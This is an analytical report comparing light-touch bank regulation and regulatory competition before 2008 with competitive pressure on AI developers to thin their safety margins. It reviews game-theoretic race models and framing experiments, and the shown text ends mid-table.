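# Light Regulation as a Competitive Advantage: Bank Oversight Before 2008 and AI Safety Margins

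## What a safety margin is and why giving it up can look like an advantage

Bank regulation is the set of rules and inspections that governments use to try to keep banks from failing and to limit the damage when they do. In the decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, governments and their agencies also competed for banks, partly by offering lighter oversight. Many governments now similarly offer companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) fewer requirements so that they can move faster than their rivals. The banking record is long enough to check whether regulated firms end up with less protection against failure when a government promotes lighter oversight as a source of speed or competitiveness.

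In this report, oversight relief means any reduction in what a regulator requires, checks or enforces, including delays, exemptions and thinner supervision. A safety margin is the protection a firm holds beyond what it would need if everything went as expected. Banking is the easier place to start because a bank's main safety margin is expressed as a number.

### The capital ratio

A bank pays for its loans and investments mostly with debt, largely deposits, which it must repay in full. The rest is capital, also called equity, which is the money shareholders put in plus the profits the bank has kept. Losses come out of capital first. The capital ratio is capital divided by assets.

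Take two banks that own identical loans worth 100 and differ only in how they paid for them.

| | Bank with 4 of its own funds | Bank with 10 of its own funds |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 |
| Debts | 96 | 90 |
| Return on own funds, on a profit of 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Assets after a loss of 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Own funds after a loss of 5 | −1 (the bank fails) | 5 (the bank survives) |

In a good year, the bank with 4 in capital looks two and a half times as profitable as the bank with 10. Its lending is no better; the higher return comes entirely from the thinner margin and lasts until the loss arrives. The table slightly understates the return of the bank with 10, which owes less and so pays less interest. At an interest rate of 3%, its profit would be 1.18 and its return about 12%, still less than half of 25%.

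Capital is a source of funding, and nobody locks it away, as Farag, Harland and Nixon stress in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer. Public argument often goes wrong by treating it as cash that a bank "holds" or sets aside. The economists Admati and Hellwig (2024) show why the difference matters in *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*. A bank with $97 billion of deposits and $3 billion of its own funds fails after losing $4 billion, even if $15 billion of its assets is cash, because it has only $96 billion to repay $97 billion. With $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of its own funds, it survives the same loss with $11 billion of its own funds left. A bank can lend out what its shareholders provide, so a higher capital requirement does not in itself reduce lending, as it would if capital were idle cash.

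The 25% comes from a standard formula, in which return on own funds equals return on assets multiplied by leverage (assets divided by own funds). Both banks in the table earn 1% on their assets, but one has leverage of 25 and the other has leverage of 10. In *Small Lessons from a Big Crisis* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, called the product "skill multiplied by luck". He found that since 2000 changes in leverage fully accounted for both the rise in British banks' return on own funds to around 24% in 2007 and its fall below zero in 2008. Across 70 large banks worldwide at the end of 2007, those that earned less on their assets tended to have more leverage. Haldane's interpretation was that banks were trying to match the returns their peers reported, and those that could not do so through better lending did so by borrowing more.

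The extra return exposes shareholders to more risk. In an example from *Banking on the State* (Alessandri and Haldane, 2009), halving a bank's capital ratio from 10% to 5% makes its shares twice as sensitive to market swings. An investor who took that risk into account would see little to admire in the 25% return, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's return may find it very attractive.

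Banks' safety margins had become very thin by the eve of the crisis. In the mid-19th century, a British bank's own funds often made up as much as half of its funding, according to Haldane's *Control rights and wrongs*. At the height of the boom before 2008, debt funded 98 cents of every dollar of bank assets worldwide, according to Haldane's *Risk off*. A fall of about 2% in the value of those assets would have used up the banks' own funds.

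How large the margin should be is a separate question. Regulators usually measure it by dividing a bank's own funds by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones, and they sometimes lower the requirement on purpose. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee responsible for the stability of the British financial system cut its benchmark from 14% to about 13%, after weighing the higher borrowing costs that come with more capital against fewer and milder crises. It reaffirmed the figure in the Bank's *The bank capital framework*. Admati and Hellwig think this kind of calculation overstates the costs, because much of what banks lose when they borrow less is a subsidy from taxpayers. Whether a lower requirement is a mistake depends on what the regulator weighed and whether attracting business was among its reasons.

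### Who pays when the margin runs out

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they put in. In the table, the bank with 4 fails with a shortfall of 1, which somebody else has to cover. Legally, that loss falls on the bank's lenders, including its depositors, but governments rarely let depositors lose their savings, so it passes to taxpayers. Alessandri and Haldane put state support for banks in Britain, the United States and the euro area during the crisis at over $14 trillion, almost a quarter of a year's world output. That total includes guarantees and loans as well as money spent, so it measures exposure, not final cost. Other banks suffer too, because depositors who see one bank fail start to doubt others with similar loans. People with no stake in any bank are also harmed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, reported that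 about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

A firm that bears only part of the cost of failing will choose a thinner safety margin than society would want. The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* illustrates this with the analogy of a ban on dumping waste in a river, which costs a dye producer $2 million and brings other people $20 million of benefit. The producer is right to call the ban expensive, but the ban still has a net benefit of $18 million.

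Some features of banking widen the gap. Lenders who expect a government rescue do not charge a fragile bank much extra, so its debt stays cheap however thin its margin gets, as Farag and colleagues explain. Tax systems also favor debt by letting companies deduct interest but not dividends. Admati and Hellwig describe a ratchet as well. Once a bank is deep in debt, adding own funds mostly makes its existing lenders safer at the shareholders' expense, so shareholders resist doing it but are happy to borrow again when the next opportunity comes.

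The argument about national competitiveness involves the same gap between private and public cost. Bankers say that strict rules at home hand business to foreign banks. Admati and Hellwig reply that a country has no reason to want business its banks win by taking risks at the public's expense, and they point to Iceland and Ireland, whose banks did very well in world markets until the crisis ruined them. The reply seems right about what a country should want, but it is less useful for predicting what governments will do, since the jobs and tax revenue come early and the losses may come under a different government.

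### Who supervised the banks before 2008

By the time of the crisis, Britain's main bank supervisor was the Financial Services Authority, which was funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulated. It became known for light-touch regulation, which relies on broad principles and firms' own judgement, with few inspections and little challenge. It supervised the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the British state had to rescue in 2008. British banks could not choose a different domestic supervisor, so the main rivalry was between London and other financial centres. The Basel accords, international agreements on minimum capital, only partly limited that rivalry.

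The American system had many more regulators. In *Financial Regulation* (2009), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state ones involved in overseeing finance. A bank's charter, or operating licence, determined which of them supervised it. A commercial bank with a national charter answered to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, while one with a state charter answered to that state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits (Rezende, 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). Savings institutions known as thrifts had another federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Services Regulatory Consolidation* lists as one of the major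 regulators. Congress voted to abolish it in 2010.

A bank could switch supervisors by changing its charter, without its current supervisor's consent. The agencies had a financial reason to care about these switches. The Comptroller's office got almost all its funding from fees paid by the banks it supervised, while many states advertised their lower fees as a reason to switch. The new supervisor was supposed to turn away unsound banks.

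Colonial Bank left state supervision for a national charter in 2003. By 2008 the Comptroller's examiners had found problems and were preparing to lower its safety rating. Colonial moved back to a state charter that year and failed in 2009. The Comptroller's office believed its findings had prompted the move. If so, the move was regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a location, legal form or regulator in order to face weaker rules. McCoy (2009) told the Senate's banking committee that the fragmented system encouraged lenders to shop for lenient regulators, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the result "a race to the weakest supervisor".

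### What could count as a margin for an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It has own funds like any other company, but those protect its creditors and do little for people whom its models might harm. What protects outsiders is a collection of practices, most of which cost time or money:

- Time and staff for testing, meaning the weeks between the end of training and release, and the number of people who spend them looking for dangerous abilities and faults.
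- The share of computing power that goes to safety work. The same chips could train the next model or serve paying customers.
- Safeguards in place before release, such as filters against help with weapons, or security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model.
- Outside checks by testers who do not work for the developer, early enough that a bad result could still delay the release.
- Readiness to pause. This takes a decision in advance about which results would stop training or release, and the resolve to stick to it while a rival carries on.

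Many developers write some of these down in a safety framework, a published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release.

AI safety has no single measure equivalent to the capital ratio. The items on the list can't be added together, so if a developer doubles its testing time but shuts out independent testers, nobody can say whether its margin grew. There is also no agreed loss to compare the margin with. A bank with 4 in capital knows that a loss of 5 would make it insolvent, but a developer can't convert six weeks of testing into an amount of harm avoided. Capital also absorbs losses from any source, even unforeseen ones, whereas a test mostly catches problems the testers thought to look for.

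Still, the bank figure is less reliable than it looks. Alessandri and Haldane note that before 2008 American banks faced a limit on simple leverage and European banks did not. European banks borrowed more, while American banks stayed within the limit but bought riskier assets, with much the same outcome. Accounting can also make the ratio look better than it is. According to Admati and Hellwig, Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had unacknowledged losses that came to more than 8% of its assets and exceeded its own funds. If a rule set one visible number for AI developers, such as a minimum number of testing days, they would probably adjust in similar ways.

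AI developers face a similar temptation to cut their safety margin, though that margin is harder to measure than a bank's. A developer that drops a month of testing can release a month earlier, and unless something goes wrong it looks like the better-run company, much as the bank with 4 does. As with a bank, outsiders would bear part of the harm from a serious failure. But AI developers have no counterpart to deposit insurance, and their investors have less reason than a bank's lenders to assume that a government will repay them.

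### Three claims to test separately

The worry about lighter oversight combines three claims, about motive, margins and cause. People often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

The claim about motive is that governments or regulators granted relief to attract or keep firms. Relief can have other causes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission laid much of the blame on a widespread belief that markets correct themselves and that financial firms can police themselves, and it also described heavy lobbying. An official who held that belief would have relaxed the rules even without competition from another financial centre.

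The next claim is that margins fell after the relief. For banks this can be measured, though the starting date makes a great difference. By Alessandri and Haldane's figures, capital ratios in Britain and the United States have fallen by a factor of around five since the start of the 20th century. During such a long decline, almost any act of deregulation would seem to have lowered margins, since they were falling before it and kept falling after. For AI developers, margins are hard even to measure.

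The hardest claim to establish is that relief caused margins to fall. Expected rescues, the tax treatment of debt and the chase after peers' returns would all have thinned margins even if the rules had not changed. Colonial's story fits the causal claim but doesn't prove it, and Rezende notes that the case against charter switching had until then rested on anecdotes like this one. Comparing banks that switched with banks that stayed does not solve the problem, because if supervisors turn away the weakest applicants, the banks that switch will be safer than average to begin with. Two agencies may also disagree in good faith about the same bank, and banks will then tend to move to the agency that rates them more favorably, even though neither has lowered its standards to attract them. With AI, the pressure may also come from competitors alone. A developer that cuts its testing short because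 a rival has just released a model has thinned its margin without any relief from oversight.

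## Formal models of competing regulators and racing developers

In a hypothetical example, two countries each host 10 firms that cannot move. Another 20 firms can move, and they go to the country with lighter oversight, or split evenly if oversight is the same. Each firm is worth 1 to its host in jobs, taxes and services, minus the expected cost of its failure. That cost is 0.2 under strict oversight and 0.4 under light oversight, so a country gains 0.8 per firm if it is strict and 0.6 if it is light.

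| | Country B is strict | Country B is light |
|---|---|---|
| Country A is strict | A gets 16, B gets 16 | A gets 8, B gets 18 |
| Country A is light | A gets 18, B gets 8 | A gets 12, B gets 12 |

When governments A and B are both strict, each hosts 20 firms and gets a payoff of 16. If A alone relaxes its oversight, it attracts all the mobile firms, hosts 30 and gets 18, while B keeps only its ten immobile firms and gets 8. A does better with light oversight whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax and each gets 12, although neither thinks light oversight is good in itself. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

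The trap depends on how many firms can move. With only four mobile firms, joint strictness gives each country 9.6. A country that relaxes alone gets 8.4, because two extra firms do not make up for the higher failure cost of the 12 it already had. Staying strict is then best for each country whatever the other does. With seven to nine mobile firms, each country does best by copying the other. With eight, for instance, a country that relaxes first gets 10.8 instead of 11.2, and one that stays strict after the other relaxes gets 8 instead of 8.4. A government in that position has reason to relax if it expects its rival to, so a false rumor could be enough to end strict oversight in both countries.

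### Regulators competing for banks

*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models two countries, each with a regulator that decides how much monitoring its banks must do. Banks can lend in both countries under their home country's rules, so banks from the laxer country have an advantage in both markets. Each regulator ignores the effect of its choice on the other country, and both set lower standards than they would if they decided together. An earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), found that the harm grows as the two financial systems become more integrated. A joint regulator would remove the problem but might have to apply one standard to both countries, which is a smaller drawback when they are similar.

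Banks are sometimes attracted by a skilled regulator rather than by lighter rules. In *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, Morrison and White (2009) model countries whose regulators differ in skill. The country with the better regulator draws banks away from the other, whose banking system ends up smaller and less efficient. A common standard counters this cherry-picking, but it also limits the better regulator to what the weaker one can manage and shrinks the banking sector in the better-regulated country. Morrison and White conclude that common rules are worth having when the regulators are about equally able, and that countries with very different regulators should keep their own rules. Their advice is much the same as Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's, but their reasoning is different.

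Regulators may also want more banks for their own benefit, as the fee-funded American agencies had reason to. Agur's *Regulatory Competition and Bank Risk Taking* models that motive, and its results under plausible numbers suggest that regulatory reform could halve the rate at which banks default. When regulators in the model become worse at monitoring, bank risk rises gradually at first, and then a crisis suddenly hits lending between banks. The estimated halving depends on the numbers chosen, but the delayed crisis suggests that a long calm after regulators loosen oversight is weak evidence of safety.

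None of these models deals directly with a government that tells its regulator to pursue growth, as Britain did in 2023. *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres* (Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis, 2024) models that case. Two of its authors work at the Bank of England, which houses the regulator concerned, though the views in it are the authors' own.

Some banks in the model are tied to one country and the rest are mobile. A regulator cannot tell which are which, since any bank can threaten to leave. Each regulator privately offers each bank a level of stringency, which covers everything from capital requirements to the volume of data requests. The scale starts at zero, the level banks themselves like best. (Zero does not mean no regulation, because banks also dislike chaos.) It runs up to a level at which banks never fail. Stricter rules cut the chance of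 failure, with diminishing returns, and they always cut bank profits. Mobile banks take the lighter offer. For a regulator, the value of each bank it hosts is:

value of a bank = α × surplus from its lending − (1 − α) × L × chance of failure

α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the regulator puts on growth, and L is the harm a failure does to others. The regulator multiplies this value per bank by the number of banks it hosts. If no bank could leave, each regulator would pick the stringency that makes a bank most valuable to it, and a regulator with a higher α would pick lower stringency.

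If a cautious regulator and a growth-minded one each set the rules they liked best, the growth-minded regulator would have lighter rules, win every mobile bank and have no reason to change. Whether the regulators undercut each other therefore depends on the cautious one. It can keep its tied banks on the terms it prefers, or it can undercut its rival and take the mobile banks as well. If few banks are mobile, or if the rival's rules are so light that the cautious regulator would strongly dislike matching them, it lets the mobile banks go. Both regulators then keep their preferred rules, and there is no competitive deregulation, meaning that neither sets lighter rules than it would if no bank could leave.

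If the two are closer in outlook, the cautious regulator does compete for the mobile banks. Since offers are private, neither regulator knows how low the other has gone, and each varies its offers unpredictably, sometimes keeping to its preferred level and sometimes going well below it. But there is a limit to how far they will relax. With the numbers from the opening game, a cautious regulator can always be sure of 8 from its ten tied banks, worth 0.8 each. If it won all 20 mobile banks it would host 30, so it would relax until each bank was worth 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27, before it did better to give up the mobile banks. The growth-minded regulator has no reason to go lower either, because its rival would not undercut it.

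This is why the regulators stop short of a race to the bottom, in which rules would fall to the level the banks themselves prefer. Cañón Salazar and colleagues present this as a general result, but it holds only if the harm from a failure is large or the cautious regulator does not care too much about growth, a condition they mention only in passing. In the example, the cautious regulator would adopt the banks' preferred rules if a bank operating under them were still worth more than 0.27 to that regulator. Thanassoulis writes in an article for Warwick Business School that if the damage from a bank failure seems small, regulators "will not be able to help themselves". Before 2008, many regulators did think it was small. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a faith in self-correcting markets that closely matches the belief that would allow a race to the bottom in the model.

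A growth goal does more damage when it is given to the cautious regulator than to the growth-minded one, because the limit of 0.27 depends only on what banks are worth to the cautious regulator. If the growth-minded regulator's government demands even more growth, the limit stays the same. The cautious regulator expects tougher competition, so it gives up more often and makes stricter offers on average. If the cautious regulator receives a growth goal instead, it values each extra bank more and will offer weaker rules to win one. The growth-minded regulator must respond, so both relax their rules, even for banks that could never have moved.

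In an example from the article for Warwick Business School, London is keener on growth than the European Union but less keen than Hong Kong. Pressure on London to grow would strengthen regulation of banks that could move only between London and the EU, because the EU would try less hard to win them. The same pressure would weaken regulation of banks that could move between London and Hong Kong. To see where real regulators stand, Cañón Salazar and colleagues counted words about growth and words about stability in annual reports from 2013 to 2023. Singapore and Hong Kong were the most growth-minded for most of that time, while Britain and the EU were more cautious. The researchers admit that the measure is crude. If it is right, the model implies that a new growth goal in Britain spreads deregulation in its rivalry with the Asian centres.

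The reassuring half of the result depends partly on the definition of competitive deregulation, which covers only a regulator going below its own preferred level. If a growth-minded regulator comes to value growth even more, its preferred level drops and it attracts more banks at that lower level, but none of this counts as competitive deregulation. In the paper's simulations, once the regulators' outlooks differ enough, widening the gap further lowers the average stringency facing mobile banks. That fall would matter to a depositor or taxpayer whatever it is called. In the model, a bank failure in one country also does no harm to the other, which was far from true in 2008.

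The share of mobile banks matters here as it did in the simple game. With four mobile banks instead of 20, the cautious regulator would stop relaxing its rules sooner, when a bank was worth 8 ÷ 14, or about 0.57, rather than 0.27. Taxes, labour laws and infrastructure all affect whether banks are willing to leave, so a government that makes its country attractive in other ways reduces the pressure on its own regulator and on foreign ones. International standards also help, but only partly, because regulators set some requirements in confidence and a treaty cannot specify how many data requests are reasonable.

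### The case for letting regulators compete

Legal scholars who favor regulatory competition think firms often have good reason to choose strong rules. *Centralization, Competition, and Privatization in Financial Regulation* (Jackson 2001) traces the argument to a dispute about American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, even one where it does little business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that states were competing for these companies in a race to the bottom. Ralph Winter and Daniel Fischel replied that investors can judge a state's law and will push companies toward states with better law. On that view, a state that let managers exploit shareholders would lose incorporations, and competition would produce better law than a single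 federal authority could.

Others wanted to extend this choice to securities law, so that a company could pick which country's rules to follow when selling shares. Roberta Romano expected the market to settle on one best standard. Stephen Choi and Andrew Guzman expected several to survive, because companies differ in what they need. Competition can also put pressure on rules that a sole regulator would leave in place. Jackson mentions the market in dollar deposits that grew up in London in the 1960s to avoid American limits on interest rates. Its growth put pressure on the American authorities to remove those limits. A single central regulator also finds it harder to experiment.

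A race to the top and a race to the bottom both require rules that differ, firms that can move and governments that respond. Which one occurs depends on whether the people who choose the rules also bear the consequences. An investor who buys shares under bad company law loses money, and so has a reason to look carefully at the law. But in banking, as Jackson notes, much of the cost of a failure falls on people who never dealt with the bank.

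The argument could work for some AI risks. A hospital that buys an AI system wants it to be accurate and to keep records private, and it might pay more for a product from a country with good oversight. A developer would then gain from having a demanding regulator, much as banks do in Morrison and White's model. But the hospital has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop the same model from helping a stranger attack someone else. For harms to outsiders, the case for competition is as weak in AI as in banking.

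### Developers racing each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with no government involved. Each team has a random capability level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster.

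Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. A win is worth only as much as the project's chance of success, so at a safety level of 0.8 the extra chance of winning adds 0.8 of a point to the team's expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now one point more likely in those cases, which lowers the expected payoff by half a point. Both teams therefore gain by cutting safety until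 it reaches 0.5, where the race ends in disaster half the time, even though each team counts a disaster as a complete loss to itself.

If the maximum capability is 2, talent matters more, and the same cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by only half as much. The cut is then never worth making, so both teams choose complete safety. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster at an enmity of 1.

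| What each team knows | Two teams, maximum capability 1 | Two teams, maximum capability 2 | Five teams, maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

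The effect of information is harder to guess. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it needs them to compete. When every team's capability is public, risk-taking depends on the size of the lead. At an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, but with any more care it could lose to a rival that took none. A lead of 0.1 therefore means a safety level of 0.1, and close races are extremely dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would be better off not knowing how they compare.

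Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, from 67% to 56% when they know only their own, and from 67% to 42% when all capabilities are public. Public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge, so how the two compare depends on how hostile the teams are.

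The result in *Racing to the Precipice* also depends on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), lets luck affect a race between two states and adds a parameter for how decisive a lead is. When decisiveness is 1, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning, and when it is 10 the same lead gives more than 99%. Cutting corners raises the chance of winning by much less when luck matters, so less decisive races are usually safer.

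In this model, public information makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is safer than private information in most cases. The earlier paper alone could be read as a case against making AI developers disclose their progress, and the later one as a case for it. Neither paper measures how decisive the AI race is, so the models alone do not justify either policy.

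They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the eventual loser's safety choices matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a shared good that each side leaves to the other. This version seems closer to real AI development, where companies behind the leader still release powerful models.

### When stricter rules or safer technology backfire

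Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation improves a race and when it makes the race worse. In their model, teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. Careful teams pay for safety and move at normal speed, while reckless teams skip that expense and move faster. Reckless teams risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, and in any round an inspector may catch them and take away that round's income. Over time, teams copy whichever behavior earns more.

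Suppose the prize is close and recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is reckless, they all reach the prize 1.5 times as fast and share it as before, but each may lose everything. Recklessness is better for the group as long as 1.5 × (1 − risk of disaster) is greater than 1, which means a risk below 33%. A reckless team that faces a careful one does better still, because it takes the whole prize. Recklessness therefore continues to spread until the risk reaches 78%. (With a speed of s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).)

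| Risk of disaster from recklessness | What teams do | What is best for the teams as a group | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Act recklessly | Recklessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Act recklessly | Safety | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Act safely | Safety | Little or none |

Regulation solves a real problem only in the middle row. As more teams join, that row covers more cases until the bottom row no longer applies, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless team that wins.

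When the prize is a long way off and everyday income matters more, however, teams tend to be careful, partly because they fear the inspector. Where the risk of disaster is also fairly small, they may be more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring improves welfare in that part of the model. This is about as direct a formal case for lighter oversight as the AI literature offers.

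Its weak point is that it defines welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams. In the main model a disaster hurts only the team that causes it, and in an extension the racers share the damage, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. This omission is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If each disaster also did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the same calculation would lower the first threshold from 33% to about 3%. The model does show that safety rules can do more harm than good when the dangers are small or fall on the developers themselves, but it does not support light oversight of dangers that fall mainly on other people.

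Making the technology itself safer can also fail to resolve the dilemma. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a risky technology over time. At each step a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

In one worked case with fairly low enmity, Stafford and colleagues varied the chance that a single use of the most powerful version causes a disaster. When that chance is below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20%, the leader can hold back too, and neither uses it until it has fully mastered the technology. An engineering advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore move both states from holding back to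 always deploying, and would raise the total chance of disaster. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer tool by using it more boldly.

The effect ends once the technology is safe enough that both states deploy it anyway. After that, every further improvement reduces the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point at a lower level of safety because they need less encouragement to deploy. The figures are for the least dangerous outcome that the states' incentives allow, so the risk between real rivals might be higher.

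A weaker state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, stays out until it has caught up. If it is both hostile and fairly capable, it gambles, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. This suggests that close races are not always the most dangerous, and that keeping a rival just behind could provoke the recklessness it is meant to prevent. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examined a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is within certain limits.

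### What the models take for granted

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check those assumptions against the world. Most of these models depend on the assumption that safety reduces speed or profit. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety takes exactly one unit off a team's score, and Cañón Salazar and colleagues assume that stricter rules reduce bank profits at every level above zero. If safety did not reduce speed or profit, firms would have no reason to move toward lighter rules, and the table at the start of this section would not apply.

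*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that regulation often does not slow AI development, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and good internal governance can speed development up. The argument is legal and has no formal model, and Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. That research suggests that regulation usually has small effects on competitiveness, which is useful evidence against claims that it does great harm. The research does not show that a particular safety test takes no time, and it is still unclear how often the time saved by skipping a test decides the outcome of a race.

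Abiri also doubts that a lead gained by skipping safety would last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, winning is worth less, and a government that gives up safety gains very little. But a small gap also means a close race. In the models, developers cut safety most in a close race when they can see each other's progress and a small lead decides the outcome. The shrinking gap therefore makes racing more dangerous if the rivals still believe the winner will gain a decisive prize.

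Another assumption is that firms can escape strict rules by moving, which is harder when the rules depend on where a firm's customers are rather than where the firm is based. Cañón Salazar and colleagues describe a model by Bahaj and Malherbe that builds on Dell'Ariccia and Marquez but makes banks follow the capital rules of the country where they lend. The race to the bottom is then weaker, and a country that raises its capital requirement does not necessarily drive bank capital away. Similarly, a rule that applied to every AI model sold in a country, wherever its developer was based, would reduce the gain from relocating.

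Governments can feel pressure to regulate lightly even when no developer threatens to leave, because they may want domestic companies to beat foreign ones. This resembles Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's original model, in which banks follow their home country's rules when they operate abroad, so banks from the laxer country have an advantage. This model is probably the better guide to AI, since the usual argument for light AI regulation is mainly about beating rival countries and only partly about where companies locate.

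The models also differ in who bears the losses from failure. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* bear the full harm of a disaster and still cut safety, so competition alone can produce the danger. When some of the harm falls on others, less competition is needed. In the version of the opening game with four mobile firms, staying strict was best for each country. If half the loss from each failure instead lands in countries outside the game, a strictly supervised firm is worth 0.9 to its host and a lightly supervised one 0.8. Joint strictness then gives each country 10.8, but a country that relaxes alone gets 11.2, so four mobile firms are now enough to make relaxing worthwhile.

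## Experiments on how describing a contest changes behaviour

The formal models treat a contest as a set of payoffs, so AI developers in them behave the same way whether a minister calls their situation a race or a partnership. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption by giving the same game different names and checking whether people play it differently.

### One game, two names

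Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, ran a prisoner's dilemma with American college students and again with Israeli pilots. (In the earlier example of the two governments, staying strict was cooperating and relaxing was defecting.) They told some players it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game", but kept the payoffs identical. Roughly a third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game, compared with roughly two-thirds in the Community Game. People who knew the players and were asked to predict their moves expected the name to matter far less than it did, and the players' reputations did not help distinguish cooperators from defectors.

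*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) describes two explanations for results like this. A game's name might change what people want, for instance by making selfishness feel acceptable, or it might change what they expect the other player to do. Expectations can matter even though defecting always earns more money, because many people are willing to give up some money to cooperate if the other player cooperates too, but don't want to be the only one cooperating.

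Ellingsen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in 2012, with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". When both players chose at the same time, the Community name produced more cooperation. The researchers then ran a version in which only one player controlled her own action, and another in which the players moved in turn, so that the second player could see what the first had done. The difference between the names vanished in both. A name that made people want to cooperate should have worked there too, so the researchers concluded that names affect beliefs. (Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, especially in a small sample.)

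Later results are less consistent. In a repeated game where some players moved first and others followed, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found significantly higher contributions under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the classic result. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. Bernold et al. found mixed effects of framing, though players' beliefs and general concern for others both predicted how much they cooperated.

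The evidence that beliefs matter is therefore more consistent than the evidence on the direction of the effect. A game's name seems to work by shaping what behaviour players expect, and different groups can interpret the same name differently. The Wall Street Game results alone don't show that the word "race" makes people reckless.

### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews economics experiments on contests in which pay depends on rank. It reports that people often gamble more when a gamble could improve their rank, when they are otherwise unlikely to win, and when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect also varies with gender, past wins and losses, and the details of the contest.

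In their own experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han directly tested how people behave in an AI race with a safety choice. They recruited participants online, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept a few units and faced no setback.

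The paper's formulas give the average earnings of a player who sticks to one choice throughout, against a rival who does the same.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

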